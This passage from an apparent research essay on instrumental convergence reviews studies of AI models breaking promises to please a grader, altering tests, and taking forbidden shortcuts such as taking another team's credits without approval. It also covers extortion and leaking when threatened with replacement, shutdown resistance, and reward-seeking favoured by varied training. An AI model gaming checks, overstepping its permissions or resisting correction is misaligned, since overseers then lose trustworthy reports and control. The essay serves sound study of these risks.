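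In one run that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task honestly. It worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it did, so it made the promise and broke it. This fits Davidson's account of acting for a reason fairly well, because the model favours acts that the grader rewards, believes that breaking the promise is such an act, and would probably have kept the promise without that belief.

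So the model seems to have broken the promise as a means to an end, because of what it believed. It is less clear whether pleasing the grader is itself a subgoal. The model might want approval for its own sake, or so that nobody modifies it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their experiments don't separate them. To separate them, we would also have to make the model believe that the grader's verdict won't affect whether anyone modifies it. A model that seeks approval only to avoid modification should then lose interest in the grader.

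Training that taught two models to cheat also made them more sensitive to what they believed about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded the models for passing tests of their programs without checking how they passed, and both learned to alter the tests. For one choice of programming style, the average effect of beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

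Someone who thinks beliefs require internal representations may want more evidence than a change in behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite some internal evidence from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and when they intervened against it during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the two beliefs had such different effects at the late checkpoint.

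In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean the documents were unsuitable.

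### Changing whether a shortcut helps

We can also keep the model's task the same and change whether a particular means would help with it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. In one, a cloud service will slow down because its team is running out of credits. The model can reduce the team's usage or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires.

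Each task came in eight versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Four of the versions are especially useful for our question:

| Policy on the shortcut | Official route | Would the shortcut help? | Runs in which models took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | Yes | 1.9% |
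| Permitted | Open | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Open | No | 0.5% |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 17.6% |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions that permit the shortcut, because they differ in whether the shortcut is useful. If models took it just because it was available, or because AI systems in stories do such things, they should have taken it about as often in both. The effect of blocking the official route also makes sense if the models were comparing options. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route first.

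Models took the shortcut no more often when the instructions described the task as critical. This may still fit the explanation, even though our courier had more reason to recharge when delivery mattered more to him, because the official route was open in those versions. Whenever it was open, models completed about 96% of the tasks that way, so the shortcut could raise their chance of success by only about four percentage points. Even when the task matters more, such a small gain may not outweigh the reasons against breaking a rule. A version that described the task as critical and also blocked the official route would have been more informative, but none of the eight versions did both.

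The researchers also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. When the official route was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck. These two changes resemble Carlsmith's suggestions to strengthen an agent's inhibitions and improve its alternatives. There were too few runs to tell us much about the size of each effect.

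Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded what models did, not what the models wanted. The results support the view that models sometimes break rules because doing so helps them with a task, but in each case someone had given them that task. Testing the instrumental convergence thesis would require giving models very different final goals and seeing whether they sought the same thing. We would then have to check that each model stopped seeking that thing when it no longer served the model's goal.

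More dramatic experiments are harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in fictional companies where they faced threats such as replacement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that some of the models resorted to extortion or leaked information, and that changing how strongly the models suspected a test changed what they did. This shows that a belief affected their behavior, but not which desire was at work. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it wants to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody will really get hurt. Studies of models resisting shutdown are hard to interpret for a different reason, since ambiguous instructions may explain much of the resistance.

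### Scoring what models write

Some researchers look for shared subgoals in what models write. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to have the right goals, and deception. Another language model judges whether each answer shows reasoning of that kind.

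Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check whether the model has earned a reward, for example by getting a sum right.) The judge marked 25.0% of answers as instrumental after the model had learned from example answers. That share rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers and to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end, about 13 percentage points below where it started. In preliminary results, the share for a larger version of the model fell by about the same amount, from 35.5% after the example answers to 22.4% at the end.

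If reinforcement learning steadily made models more inclined to seek power, we would not expect this pattern. However, the agreement rate between the two judges gives us little reason to rely on the labels. GPT-4o was the main judge, and Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same answers. The two agreed on 68.75% of them, but GPT-4o answered "no" so often that a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with it on 68.3%. At the peak, the two judges agreed on 42 of the 76 answers, and an always-"no" judge would have agreed with GPT-4o on 41. Gemini presumably did not answer "no" every time, so the two may still have agreed more than they would by chance.

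Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect labels would not show that the model had a goal. A model that describes how an AI system might copy itself to avoid deletion may be reasoning about its own future, but it may also be continuing the story the prompt began. Some of the prompts use openly harmful language, although the researchers found that the wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. A low score also does not show that a model has no such goal, since it may have learned not to write about it.

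InstrumentalEval could provide better evidence if it paired each task with a version in which the same behaviour would not help. Suppose a model writes that it would copy itself to finish a long research project. We could ask the same question but add that another system has already finished the project. If the model still planned to copy itself, its stated reason would not explain its plan.

### Subgoals that come from training

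Training can also lead many models to pursue the same thing without any of them working out that it would serve their goals. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests may not have reasoned that keys are useful. Collecting them had helped it earn rewards, so training made the behaviour more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied, without changing the amount, will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

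A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. It needs 50 attempts in one environment to learn a trick that works only there. It could also learn to work out what a grader wants, which takes 300 attempts but works everywhere, so attempts in any environment count. The results depend on how many environments share the 1,000 attempts:

| Environments | Attempts in each | Attempts needed to learn every local trick | What the model learns first |
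|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 200 | The local tricks |
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 | To work out what the grader wants |

With four environments, the model already does well in all of them by the time it could have learned about graders, so learning about them would help it little. With a hundred, it never gets enough practice to learn even one of the tricks that work only in a single environment.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more detailed model, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that what a language model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to others, and that reward-seeking gives it some advantage on average. Varied training might not favour reward-seeking if thinking about the grader took a lot of effort and added little to what the language model could already do. As one reader of the post observed, arithmetic is useful in many environments too. More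 varied training should therefore encourage many general abilities, most of which we would be glad for a language model to have.

This route to a shared subgoal differs from means-end reasoning because training favours a behaviour for its past results, whereas an agent that reasons its way to a subgoal pursues it for the results it expects. A trained behaviour may continue when it no longer helps, as the courier's recharging might if it became a habit.

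The two routes can also lead to different expectations about which agents will share a subgoal. Agents that reason about what would serve their goals may adopt the same subgoal even if they learned in completely different ways, as long as it would be worth pursuing for each of them. If the subgoal comes from training, we should expect it mainly in agents with similar training, whatever their final goals. A developer could then remove it by changing the training, even if it remained just as useful to the agent.

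A model may take both routes at once. Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more responsive to what its grader rewards. The late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed that this would earn a reward, and usually kept it when it believed the opposite, so training didn't simply give the model a habit of breaking promises.
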